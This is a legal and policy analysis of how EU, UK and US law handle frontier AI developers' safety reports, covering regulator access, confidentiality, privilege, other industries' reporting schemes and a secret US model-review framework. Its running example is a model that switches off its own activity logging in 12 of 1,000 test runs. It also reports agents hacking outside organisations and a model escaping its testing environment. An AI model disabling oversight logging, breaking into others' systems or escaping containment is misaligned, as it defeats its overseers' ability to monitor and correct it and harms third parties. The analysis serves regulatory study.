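Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models itself and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, whereas California's is $1 million per violation. Supplying incomplete or misleading information can also lead to a fine.

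The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "a first tool of choice". But it moved quickly to formal requests, sending the first on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about agents that had hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face. The AI Office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including the number of incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

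These cases may show the limits of the law. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its developer's testing environment. If the Act does not cover such a model, the AI Office may have no power to demand reports on some of the most worrying incidents.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the AI Office can also request the same access to a model that the developer's own employees have, including the weights. It can require the company to switch off any logging that would record what the officials do. They could therefore rerun the 1,000 tests without the company seeing which results interested them. Christoph describes the responsible unit as small, however, so they may not have time to do this. Uuk summarises an open letter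 complaining that the most demanding duties still rest on companies' own declarations.

Companies have one limited protection against incriminating themselves. In a 1989 competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission may not force a company to admit that it broke the law, but may demand documents and facts even if they prove that it did. If the same rule applies to AI, the company must hand over the figure of 12 in 1,000 but need not agree that the failures violated the Act.

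### What Article 78 keeps confidential

The AI Act's confidentiality rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, binds the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act. It has applied since August 2025, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Outside experts who test models for the Commission must promise to follow the rule too. A company harmed by a leak can sue the EU for damages, whereas the American Trade Secrets Act gives companies no right to sue.

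Article 78 protects trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. It also protects inspections, legal proceedings and public security. Officials may ask only for data they strictly need, must guard it against hackers and must delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion reduces the danger of storing descriptions of unfixed weaknesses in government files, but it may leave the AI Office without old reports to compare with new ones.

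The protection for trade secrets does not apply where an exception in EU trade secrets law allows disclosure to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. Article 78 also leaves authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings, and it preserves duties to provide information under national criminal law. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have signed an arrangement that guarantees adequate secrecy. An American agency might struggle to give that guarantee, because FOIA would apply to its copy.

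More detailed rules apply once the Commission opens proceedings that could end in a fine. The Commission can ask a company to mark its business secrets and justify each claim, and may treat anything the company fails to mark as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret if it finds an overriding interest in doing so. The company then has a week to object, and the Commission must wait at least another week after its final decision before disclosing the secret.

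If the Commission uses the example report as evidence against a second developer, that developer's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read the full text. They could not show it to their client and could use it only in that case or related ones. A company that gave the Commission documents voluntarily is treated as having agreed to this access.

### Asking Brussels for a report

The EU's freedom of information law, Regulation 1049/2001, still applies to Model Reports despite Article 78. Anyone who lives in the EU, and any organisation registered there, can ask the Commission for documents it holds, including documents companies wrote. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, without weighing the public interest in disclosure. This exception would probably cover instructions for making a model switch off its logging.

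The exceptions for commercial interests, legal advice and investigations are weaker because they do not apply when there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. FOIA's exemption for business information has no such override. Requesters seldom win on this ground, because EU courts require a specific reason why the public needs the particular document. A reporter would have a better chance arguing that customers are relying on a safeguard that fails than appealing to transparency in general.

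The Commission usually has to examine each document before refusing to release it, but courts have accepted general presumptions of secrecy for some kinds of file. The energy company EnBW requested the Commission's file on a price-fixing cartel so that it could sue the members for damages. In 2014, the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to presume that releasing the file would harm the investigation and the companies' commercial interests. It relied on competition law's own strict rules about who may see such a file.

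The AI procedure rules limit access in much the same way, so the Commission has a good argument for a similar presumption once it opens proceedings against a developer. The argument is weaker for a routine Model Report that nobody is investigating. A report might therefore become harder for the public to get when the AI Office begins to suspect a problem.

### PTC's drug trial

The best precedent for releasing an AI report comes from medicine. In 2014 the EU conditionally approved Translarna, PTC Therapeutics' drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, for a year at a time while PTC gathered more evidence. Another drug company then asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for PTC's report on a clinical trial. In 2015 the agency decided to release nearly all of it, blacking out details such as batch numbers and PTC's discussions with the American drug regulator.

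PTC sued to keep the whole report secret. It argued that courts should presume such reports confidential, and that competitors could use the report's methods and data to get their own drugs approved. The EU's lower court, the General Court (2018), ruled against PTC and found no general presumption of confidentiality. PTC appealed, and an independent adviser to the Court of Justice recommended that PTC should win.

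The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed PTC's appeal in January 2020, along with a similar one from the animal health company MSD over toxicology reports. According to The IPKat's *The right of the public to access documents* (2020), it was the Court's first ruling on access to files from drug approvals. The Court held that an agency may rely on a general presumption but never has to. If the agency examines the document instead, the company must show a foreseeable and concrete risk of commercial harm. PTC's general warning that rivals might misuse the data was not enough, because PTC had not explained to the EMA which passages would cause harm or how.

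cep's *Third-party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency*, an analysis from a German think tank, criticises the Court for acknowledging the risk of misuse without acting on it. The ruling can also look harsh beside Sarepta's victory in the American *Seife* case, which concerned a drug for the same disease. But Sarepta had explained in detail how rivals could use its methods, so the difference may owe as much to preparation as to law.

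### Would the same reasoning release an AI report?

As under FOIA, the company in the example report would find it harder to protect the figure of 12 in 1,000 than a full account of its test methods. For several years after a drug's approval, EU law stops rivals from relying on the original maker's data to get their own versions approved. AI developers have no such protection, so a rival that copied a company's test methods could use them without delay.

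The regulator's attitude matters even more. The EMA wanted to release PTC's report and had a long-standing policy of openness. The Court upheld that choice, but did not say that the agency would have been wrong to rely on a presumption. If the AI Office refused a request for a Model Report, the reporter would have to overcome both Article 78 and whatever presumption the Commission claimed. *PTC* therefore gives good legal support to a regulator that wants to disclose, but much less help to a reporter whose request is refused.

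EU law has forced the release of company safety tests in one area. In 2019 the General Court overturned the EU food safety authority's refusal to release studies of whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. A separate law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information about emissions into the environment, and the court held that the studies contained such information. No equivalent presumption exists for AI reports, but a legislature that wanted the public to see certain findings, such as failure rates, could write one.

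A reporter could also complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions but cannot overrule them. In November 2026 the Ombudsman found maladministration in the Commission's refusal to release a mining company's application documents (*Commission's refusal to give public access to lithium mining project application*, 2026). Going to court is slower. PTC's rival waited more than four years for PTC's report because a judge suspended its release while the case continued.

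### A company's own lawyers

In 2003, Commission officials investigating price-fixing searched the offices of Akzo Nobel, a Dutch chemicals company, and a subsidiary near Manchester. They copied two emails between the subsidiary's manager and an Akzo lawyer about competition law. The company claimed privilege, pointing out that the lawyer belonged to the Dutch bar. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court of Justice held that the emails were not privileged because a lawyer who depends on an employer for a salary cannot be fully independent of it.

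The ruling concerns the Commission's competition investigations, and national authorities can still follow their own countries' rules. But the Commission also enforces the AI Act against model developers, and its new procedural rules for doing so do not mention privilege, so it will probably apply the same approach as in competition cases. EU law would then protect an outside lawyer's advice about the company's defence if the lawyer is qualified in the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries). It would not protect advice from the company's general counsel, and might not protect advice from an outside law firm in San Francisco.

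This could expose document C, the lawyer's assessment of liability. The company's best answer might be that Article 78 limits requests to what is strictly necessary, and that officials do not need legal advice to judge a safeguard. If the AI Office insisted, the company should object in writing before complying. Otherwise an American court might treat the disclosure as voluntary and find that the company had waived privilege.

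### Limited waiver in England

English law protects advice from in-house lawyers, but it lets fewer employees speak for the client than American law does. In 2003 the Court of Appeal limited the main privilege to people whom the organisation had authorised to seek or receive legal advice. The questionnaire answers that the U.S. Supreme Court protected in *Upjohn* might therefore not qualify. Document B would not qualify either, even if a lawyer had asked the engineer to write it, unless the company had expected a lawsuit and the memo's main purpose was to prepare for it.

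A company that shows a privileged document to the authorities runs much less risk of losing privilege in England than in America. In *British Coal v. Dennis Rye (No 2)* (1988), British Coal suspected a company of fraud and prepared documents for a lawsuit against it. British Coal gave the documents to the police, and the prosecution passed them to the defendants for the criminal trial. When British Coal later sued, the defendants argued that it had lost privilege. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that British Coal had handed over the documents only to help the criminal case and that penalising it for doing so would be against public policy.

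Banks have relied on the same principle. In *Property Alliance Group v. RBS* (2015), a property company sued the Royal Bank of Scotland over financial contracts tied to Libor, an interest rate that several banks had manipulated. RBS had shown privileged documents to regulators in several countries under confidentiality agreements. Much like the agreements that failed to protect Qwest, these allowed the regulators to pass the documents on in some circumstances. Mr Justice Birss held that RBS could still withhold the documents from the property company.

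However, RBS had pointed in its defence to what the British regulator's published decision did and did not find. The judge held that the bank could not do this while keeping its settlement talks about that decision secret. An AI company could face the same problem if it wanted to tell a court that a regulator had found nothing wrong.

Limited waiver matters in Britain because regulators there usually cannot demand privileged documents unless a statute clearly allows it, so a company can refuse to hand them over. Judge Boggs had this situation in mind when he defended selective waiver. But the protection depends on keeping the document confidential, and a company could hardly withhold it from anyone if the regulator published it.

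### Requests to the AI Security Institute

In July 2025, the experts who drafted the EU code praised the hiring at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had no law to enforce at the time. The institute tests models with companies' consent, so it cannot fine a company for refusing or for filing a vague summary. Because it is part of a government department, anyone can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act.

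Three exemptions are likely to matter:

- **Confidences:** The department can withhold information it obtained from a company if releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which the company could sue successfully. There is no separate public interest test, but a court hearing such a lawsuit would itself ask whether the public interest justified disclosure.
- **Commercial interests:** The department can withhold trade secrets, or information whose release would probably harm someone's commercial interests, but only if the public interest in secrecy is greater.
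- **National security:** The department must usually weigh the public interest here as well. Information that came from an intelligence agency is exempt without any weighing.

If the company gave the institute its 1,000 test results under a secrecy agreement, the first exemption would probably protect them. That exemption might not apply if the institute ran the tests itself, because the findings would not have come from the company, as in the American hearing aid case. The department would then probably have to show that releasing the figure of 12 in 1,000 would harm the company, and that this harm outweighed the public's interest in knowing.

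Because the testing is voluntary, the department could also argue that companies would stop cooperating if their results became public. The companies have this much influence because the tester needs their permission.

### The three documents in Europe

Injured people in most EU countries have had no equivalent of American discovery. A new product liability directive, which treats software as a product, changes that for products sold after 9 December 2026. Once an injured person has a plausible case, a judge can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. English courts already require both sides to disclose important documents, but each side can generally use the other's documents only in that lawsuit until someone reads them out in open court.

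The table assumes that the company's own lawyer wrote document C.

| Document | EU AI Office | Reporter asking the Commission | UK AI Security Institute | Injured person suing in England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, raw results | Can demand it | Might get the failure count, but probably not the methods | Only if the company agrees | Can probably get it |
| B, engineer's memo | Can demand it | Uncertain, and harder during an investigation | Only if the company agrees | Can probably get it |
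| C, lawyer's assessment | Can probably demand it if it is strictly necessary | Very unlikely to get it | Only if the company agrees | Cannot get it, even if the institute has seen it |

An American company cannot count on an American court reaching the English result. If it voluntarily gave document C to the British institute, a plaintiff in California could argue that the company had waived the privilege, and a federal court that followed *Pacific Pictures* would probably agree. Rule 502 would not limit the scope of that waiver, because it covers disclosures to American federal agencies, not foreign ones.

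## What happened when other industries' safety reports were protected?

American law protects some safety reports in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, with very different results. Aviation workers file more than 10,000 protected reports a month. Hospitals have spent years in court over records that state law also requires them to keep, which makes medicine the closest analogy to a mandated AI report. Companies can share information about cyberattacks under strong secrecy rules, but the amount they share has risen and fallen mostly for other reasons.

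### A near miss at Dulles

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew thought permission to approach the runway also allowed them to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

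The FAA wanted to hear about such near misses, but it also fines pilots and suspends their licences. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA expected this enforcement role to discourage reporting. The FAA therefore paid NASA, the space agency, to run the scheme as a neutral third party, and NASA began taking reports in April 1976.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report to NASA on a form that has a strip for the reporter's name. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date, post it back as proof of filing and remove identifying details from the report. If the FAA learns of the same incident from another source, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine or suspend the pilot if the violation was unintentional, the pilot had no other violation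 in the past five years, and the pilot can prove that he or she filed a report within ten days.

FAA regulations also forbid the agency to use the reports, or anything derived from them, to punish anyone. Such a broad limit is easier to apply to these reports than to an AI company's, because FAA staff don't see the reporter's name and so can't trace a report to its source.

The scheme excludes accidents and crimes, and NASA passes reports of these to investigators with the names still on them. A similar scheme for AI would cover the 12 logging failures in the example report, which happened in a test, but not an incident in which the same behaviour hurt someone.

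NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. It now has more than 2.3 million, according to the scheme's newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*. General Aviation News (2023) reported that NASA expected to send about 243 alerts that year to whoever could fix a particular hazard, or roughly one alert for every 440 reports. The other reports are still useful because researchers can search the public database for patterns, but somebody has to process them first. An older article by the news organisation InvestigateWest found that about ten part-time experts read every report within three days but could fully process only 20% of them.

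Nobody can say how many crashes the scheme has prevented, because flying has become safer for many other reasons. The number of reports is better evidence that people will report their own mistakes when they trust the recipient and get something in return.

### What airlines tell the FAA

Airlines also run programmes in which the regulator does see the reports. An employee reports a mistake to a committee, usually made up of people from the airline, the union and the FAA, and the committee decides what to correct. The FAA generally does not punish people whose reports the committee accepts. The committee rejects reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

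Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, the FAA must keep voluntary safety information secret if it finds that disclosure would discourage people from providing such information, which it needs for its safety work, and that secrecy is consistent with its safety duties. The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) established the procedure, known as Part 193. The FAA can still publish summaries without names, and can disclose information to correct a danger or help a criminal investigation. The U.S. Code section now also binds third parties that receive the information from the FAA, which closes one of the gaps in protection when information is shared onward.

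These protections do not cover reports that the law requires. A separate provision, the U.S. Code's *Limitation on disclosure of safety information*, exempts certain safety reports from FOIA only if the sender provided them voluntarily and was not required to submit them, so the FAA had to defend the secrecy of Boeing's 737 MAX documents under the ordinary exemption for business information. Congress wrote the aviation rules so that volunteers would keep reporting. A company cannot lawfully stop filing a mandatory AI report, but it can make the report vaguer.

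The aviation secrecy rules also bind the FAA and anyone it shares reports with, but they do not stop a court from ordering an airline to hand over its own copies. After an American Airlines jet hit a mountain in Colombia in 1995, a federal judge in Florida recognised a limited privilege for employees' reports. A federal judge in Kentucky refused to do the same after a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway in 2006 and 49 people died. So when an employee writes a report, the airline cannot be sure that a plaintiff will never read it.

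A fall in reports is hard to interpret in these programmes. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports about 1,458 events at charter operators in 2025, and treats the decline from earlier years as an encouraging sign that safety measures are working. But when reports dipped earlier that year, the foundation warned that employees might be taking part less. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, thought lower participation was the more likely explanation, because NASA was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. An AI regulator that received fewer incident reports would face the same uncertainty, and might have no second scheme to compare them with.

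### Accident findings that juries do not see

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, is separate from the FAA and cannot fine anyone. It publishes its findings, including its view of what caused a crash, but federal law bars the use of any part of its accident report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. The law therefore limits how the report can be used without making it confidential.

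The rule hinders injured people's lawsuits less than it might seem to. Under the board's regulations, the rule covers the board's conclusions about cause but not its investigators' factual reports, so plaintiffs can use those reports. They can also question the investigators about facts, though not opinions, and hire their own experts to explain what went wrong. If a similar board investigated the example report, the plaintiff could prove that the model switched off its logging in 12 of 1,000 runs, but could not rely on the board's opinion that the safeguard was inadequate.

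The board has made more than 15,000 safety recommendations across all kinds of transport since 1967, and by its own count recipients have adopted more than four-fifths of them. Publication probably helps, because an airline that ignores a recommendation knows that everyone can read it. But the rule offers little to a company that mainly fears bad press, and the board usually starts work after an accident, when it is too late to hide the problem.

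### Records that hospitals must keep anyway

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a scientific advisory body, estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. It recommended protecting reports of errors so that doctors and nurses could learn from them. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which lets hospitals and other providers send reports and analyses to patient safety organisations. These organisations, which are mostly private and are listed by the federal health department, study reports from many hospitals and advise the hospitals on what to change.

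The act makes this material privileged and confidential. Plaintiffs cannot obtain it or use it in court, FOIA does not cover it, and professional boards generally cannot use it to discipline a doctor. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it can be fined. A judge can allow its use in a criminal case, but only after reading it privately and finding that it contains important evidence of a crime and that this evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere.

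The act does not protect medical records, bills or other original records, or anything a hospital collects or keeps separately from its reporting to a patient safety organisation. It also leaves in place the hospital's duties to keep records and report to the state. Many states require hospitals to investigate and record serious incidents, so a single report by a nurse might serve both the state's requirements and the hospital's reporting to a patient safety organisation.

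In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's highest court held that information normally found in the incident reports that state regulations required hospitals to keep was not privileged, even if a hospital had put it in its protected patient safety system. Luvetta Goff had died after spinal surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital, and her estate sued the surgeons. The estate asked for a report that a surgical nurse had entered in the hospital's system.

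Without that rule, a hospital could escape a state record-keeping duty by choosing where to store the record. State inspectors and patients would then lose access to documents they could have seen before 2005, even though Congress said it was leaving the states' requirements in place. The surgeons reasonably answered that the plaintiff could still get the medical records and question everyone in the operating room, whereas the nurse might write less next time if the report were disclosed. The same court softened its position in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016), ruling that a judge has no reason to search the protected system if the hospital has met its state duties with other documents.

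The federal health department took a similar view in guidance it issued in May 2016, while the U.S. Supreme Court was considering whether to hear the Kentucky case. The department said that material a hospital prepares to satisfy an outside legal duty is not protected, and that a hospital must meet such duties with unprotected material. The Court declined to hear the case the following month.

The Florida Supreme Court went further in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017). Voters had amended the state constitution in 2004 to give patients access to records of "any adverse medical incident". Marie Charles's family asked for such records after she suffered a severe neurological injury. The hospital handed over the reports it had to file with the state but withheld others it had sent to a patient safety organisation. The court ordered their release, reasoning that state law required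 the hospital to create and keep these records too, and that the federal act did not override the voters' amendment.

In 2024 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, read the act more broadly. It held that the act can protect a document even if the hospital did not create it solely for a patient safety organisation. That helps a hospital that also uses an analysis for another purpose, but it helps less if the state required the analysis.

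If Congress copied the 2005 act for AI developers without changing its wording, the summary filed by the company in the example report would be unprotected, because the law would require the company to file it. The raw results, document A, would also be unprotected, because the company ran the tests for its own purposes and needed the results for its filing. The engineer's memo, document B, might qualify for protection if she wrote it for an AI version of a patient safety organisation. The company would then have a reason to keep two sets of records, a frank one for an adviser and a thin one for the regulator. Lawyers already advise something similar for privileged tests like Workday's.

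### Did protection make hospitals report?

The health department's inspector general surveyed hospitals and found in 2019 that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those, 97% considered the arrangement valuable, and 80% said feedback had helped to prevent further harm. These figures reflect the hospitals' opinions rather than measured improvements.

Hospitals had another reason besides privilege to join a patient safety organisation. Under the Affordable Care Act, insurers selling through the public marketplaces may contract with a hospital of more than 50 beds only if it works with such an organisation or meets an alternative standard. Still, about four in ten hospitals had not joined one fourteen years after Congress created the privilege. The inspector general listed uncertainty about the legal protections among the obstacles. The national database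 meant to combine the reports published its first figures only in 2019.

A 2012 study by the same inspector general suggests that fear of lawsuits may not be the main problem. Hospitals' internal reporting systems picked up only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. In most of the missed cases, staff did not think of the event as something to report. Making the reports privileged would not have changed that, but a clearer definition of a reportable event might have. OpenAI made a similar judgement when it did not disclose its agents' attempt on Australia's national health institute.

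### Sharing the attackers' tracks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages but does not require companies to tell the government and one another about threats to their computers. It covers defences that worked and "cyber threat indicators", such as an internet address that an attacker used.

The act, as set out in the U.S. Code, combines most of the protections discussed so far. Giving an indicator to the federal government does not waive any privilege. Officials must withhold it from FOIA requesters "without discretion", and state records laws do not apply to it. Federal agencies may use it only for listed purposes, such as finding security weaknesses, preventing death or serious harm and prosecuting certain crimes. No government may use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, although officials may draw on it when writing cybersecurity rules. The act also shields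 companies from lawsuits over sharing indicators, including antitrust claims.

An indicator mostly describes what the attacker did, so a company can share it without admitting that its own security was poor. The act would protect very little of the frank criticism that breach lawyers edit out of reports.

Companies and agencies can share cyber threat indicators through an automated service run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

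| Year | Indicators and defences shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

Sharing fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped participating. That agency had been contributing about nine million items and did not need the act's protection from lawsuits. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one cybersecurity company, which supplied 89% of what all participants could see. The act's legal protections stayed the same throughout, so they cannot explain the fall or the recovery.

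Volume was also a poor measure of usefulness. DHS OIG (2022) found that participation grew in 2019 and 2020 but that the agency made limited progress on the quality of the information. Participants told the agency they had trouble identifying which indicators mattered to their industry. For the 2025 review, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied, all private organisations. They found the service useful, but those that replied may well be its keenest users.

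### A law that keeps expiring

The 2015 act expired on 30 September 2025 because Congress did not renew it in time. Companies went six weeks without its protections, and the act lapsed again for a few days at the end of January 2026, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that the president signed a renewal on 3 February that applied retroactively from the original expiry date. Companies that had shared information while the act was lapsed were therefore covered, but they could not have known that at the time.

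DiMolfetta reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the next renewal, due by 11 December, to last until 2035. Most of Congress seems willing, but Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't allow a long extension unless it bans officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The dispute is unrelated to whether the protections work.

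The lapses are a rough test of how much companies depend on the law. Michael Daniel, who heads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. This is one person's impression, and his members were already used to sharing before the law lapsed. Companies also had good reason to expect a renewal. An AI developer would have more to lose from a lapse, because a candid safety report describes the company's own failures and could still hurt it in a lawsuit years later.

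### The reporting mandate that has not started

In 2022 Congress decided that voluntary sharing was not enough and passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. Companies in sectors such as energy, finance and health care will have to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Unlike the aviation and hospital schemes, this act protects mandatory reports.

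Its protections, in section 681e of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, are more thorough than anything in California's SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. They exempt the reports from state records laws and from FOIA, and they include the FOIA citation that the FRONTIER Act lacks. Filing a report does not waive any privilege. No government may use information obtained solely through a report to regulate the company that filed it, unless that government has agreed to accept such reports in place of those it requires. Reports, and any documents the company created solely to prepare them, cannot be demanded in discovery or used in court.

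The act limits that last protection, giving a company no defence against discovery of any other record. If the example report fell under such a law, a plaintiff could not get the filed summary or its drafts, which exist only because of the reporting duty. The plaintiff could still get documents A and B, because the company created them for other reasons. The company could show the regulator document C, the lawyer's assessment of liability, without losing privilege. This act deals with the problem in *Tibbs* better than the 2005 act does, because a company gains nothing by moving an existing record into the protected file.

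The bar on regulatory use may be weaker than it looks because it covers information obtained "solely" through the report. It may work like the narrow use limit in the earlier example, which barely changed the company's incentives.

The act is also harsher on companies that fail to report, which gives them a reason to report before the agency asks. The agency can request the information and, if the company does not answer adequately, issue a subpoena. It can pass what it learns from the subpoena to prosecutors and regulators, who may use it to punish the company.

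This is the best-drafted American protection for mandatory safety reports, but it has not yet protected any mandatory reports from companies. The agency proposed a detailed rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to the agency.

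### How much of this applies to AI developers?

NASA can hide a pilot's identity because thousands of pilots use the same airports. There are too few frontier AI developers to stay anonymous this way, so they would have to rely on a legal promise that the government will not use the report against them. That promise would be harder to keep than a pilot's anonymity, since nobody in the agency knows who the pilot is. Taking reports from individual engineers would not fully solve this, because perhaps a dozen people would know about the 12 logging failures, and their employer could probably guess who had reported them.

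Pilots and AI developers also report from different positions. A pilot who ignores a hazard may die in the next crash, and the relief from punishment goes to the pilot personally, not the airline. An AI developer reports as a company, after its lawyers have read the draft. If the people at risk are strangers, protection alone will do less to make the company candid than it does for pilots.

In cybersecurity, the reporting company is usually the victim of a crime, even if its defences were weak. An AI developer may be reporting damage that its own model did to someone else, so copying the 2022 act word for word could have odd results. The act lets officials use a report to investigate and prosecute crimes "arising out of" the incident. The suspect in an ordinary hack is the hacker, but if a developer reported that its agent had broken into a hospital's network, the developer itself might be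 the suspect. Prosecutors could then use its report for leads, though not as evidence in court. The hospital would also have a claim against the developer, and would object strongly to a law that hid evidence the developer already had.

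## How can outsiders check a regulator whose evidence is secret?

Companies may tell a regulator more if it keeps their information secret, but secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge what the regulator does with that information. Outsiders can partly make up for this if they know the regulator's rules and someone independent can read the evidence. In 2026 the US government set up a review of frontier models under rules it would not publish, and a nonprofit went to court to obtain the rules.

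### A rulebook that only the companies have seen

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine their models. The department later removed the details from its website. In June President Trump signed an executive order that created a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and told officials to develop a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the order left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models to cover.

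On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to discuss the framework. The companies agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it. Reporters learned some of its contents from people who knew about the briefing. A developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, during which the company's own staff would have limited access to it. The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk. Nolan's source said that neither term was clearly defined.

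Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August. In early September it sued over a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). The White House science office soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they revealed almost nothing beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions.

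Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the legal authority for it, the list of "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that the government still declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October, which said that officials had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them, even in part.

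### The government's grounds for refusing

The most important of the 30 records is a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under FOIA's exemptions for classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and internal deliberations. It did not claim the exemption for companies' business secrets for this document.

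The claim about deliberations looks the weakest. The exemption for deliberations fits a draft executive order of 24 May, which the government also withheld. But the Supreme Court held in a 1975 case about the National Labor Relations Board that the exemption does not protect the rules an agency applies. Officials had reportedly finished the framework by 1 August, three days before they met the companies. The government might answer that the text of 31 July was still a draft.

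Classification is harder to challenge because judges usually defer to officials about what would harm national security. Protect Democracy could still ask whether everyone at the companies who saw the framework had a security clearance. If some did not, the government would have to explain why it could show the text to them but not to the public. The judge can also read the seven pages privately before ruling.

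Protect Democracy waited 12 weeks for its refusal, and some requesters wait much longer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025, and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request.

### Rules, results and decisions

A regulator can keep its rules, test results or decisions secret, each for different reasons. Test results, except for simple counts of failures, need the most protection because their details can help attackers and competitors.

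A regulator can publish most of its rules without harm. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that the government should hide details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but he sees no justification for hiding the criteria or the definition of a covered model. There is a stronger case for hiding the test questions, since a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. But that is a reason to hide them from developers in particular, who are the only outsiders to have been briefed on the framework.

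A regulator's decision usually reveals little technical information. A company might fear that news of a delayed release would drive away investors, and a government might worry that announcing it had blocked a model would show spies which one was worth stealing. Both concerns would fade once the company had fixed the problem and released the model, so they are better reasons to delay publishing the decision than to keep it secret permanently.

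Suppose an AI safety office has a rule to delay any model that switches off its activity logging in more than 1% of test runs. The model in the example report did so in 1.2%, but the office clears it anyway. Whether outsiders can detect this depends on what the office publishes.

| What the office publishes | What an outsider would reasonably conclude |
|---|---|
| The decision | The model met some standard |
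| The rule and the decision | The model failed in 1% of runs or fewer, which is false |
| The result and the decision | The office accepts a failure rate of 1.2%, perhaps from every company |
| All three | The office broke its own rule and should explain why |

Publishing the rule without the result could mislead the public in this case. It would still help, because a company engineer who knew the result would realise that the office had made an exception.

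### Favouritism, mistakes and trust

Londoño mainly objects that people cannot trust a test they know nothing about. If the government clears a model, they may suspect that the company has friends in the White House or that the testers missed a serious flaw. They may also suspect that a company is out of favour if the government restricts its models, as it did when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, told Marcus that secret rules were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", as well as for avoidable mistakes.

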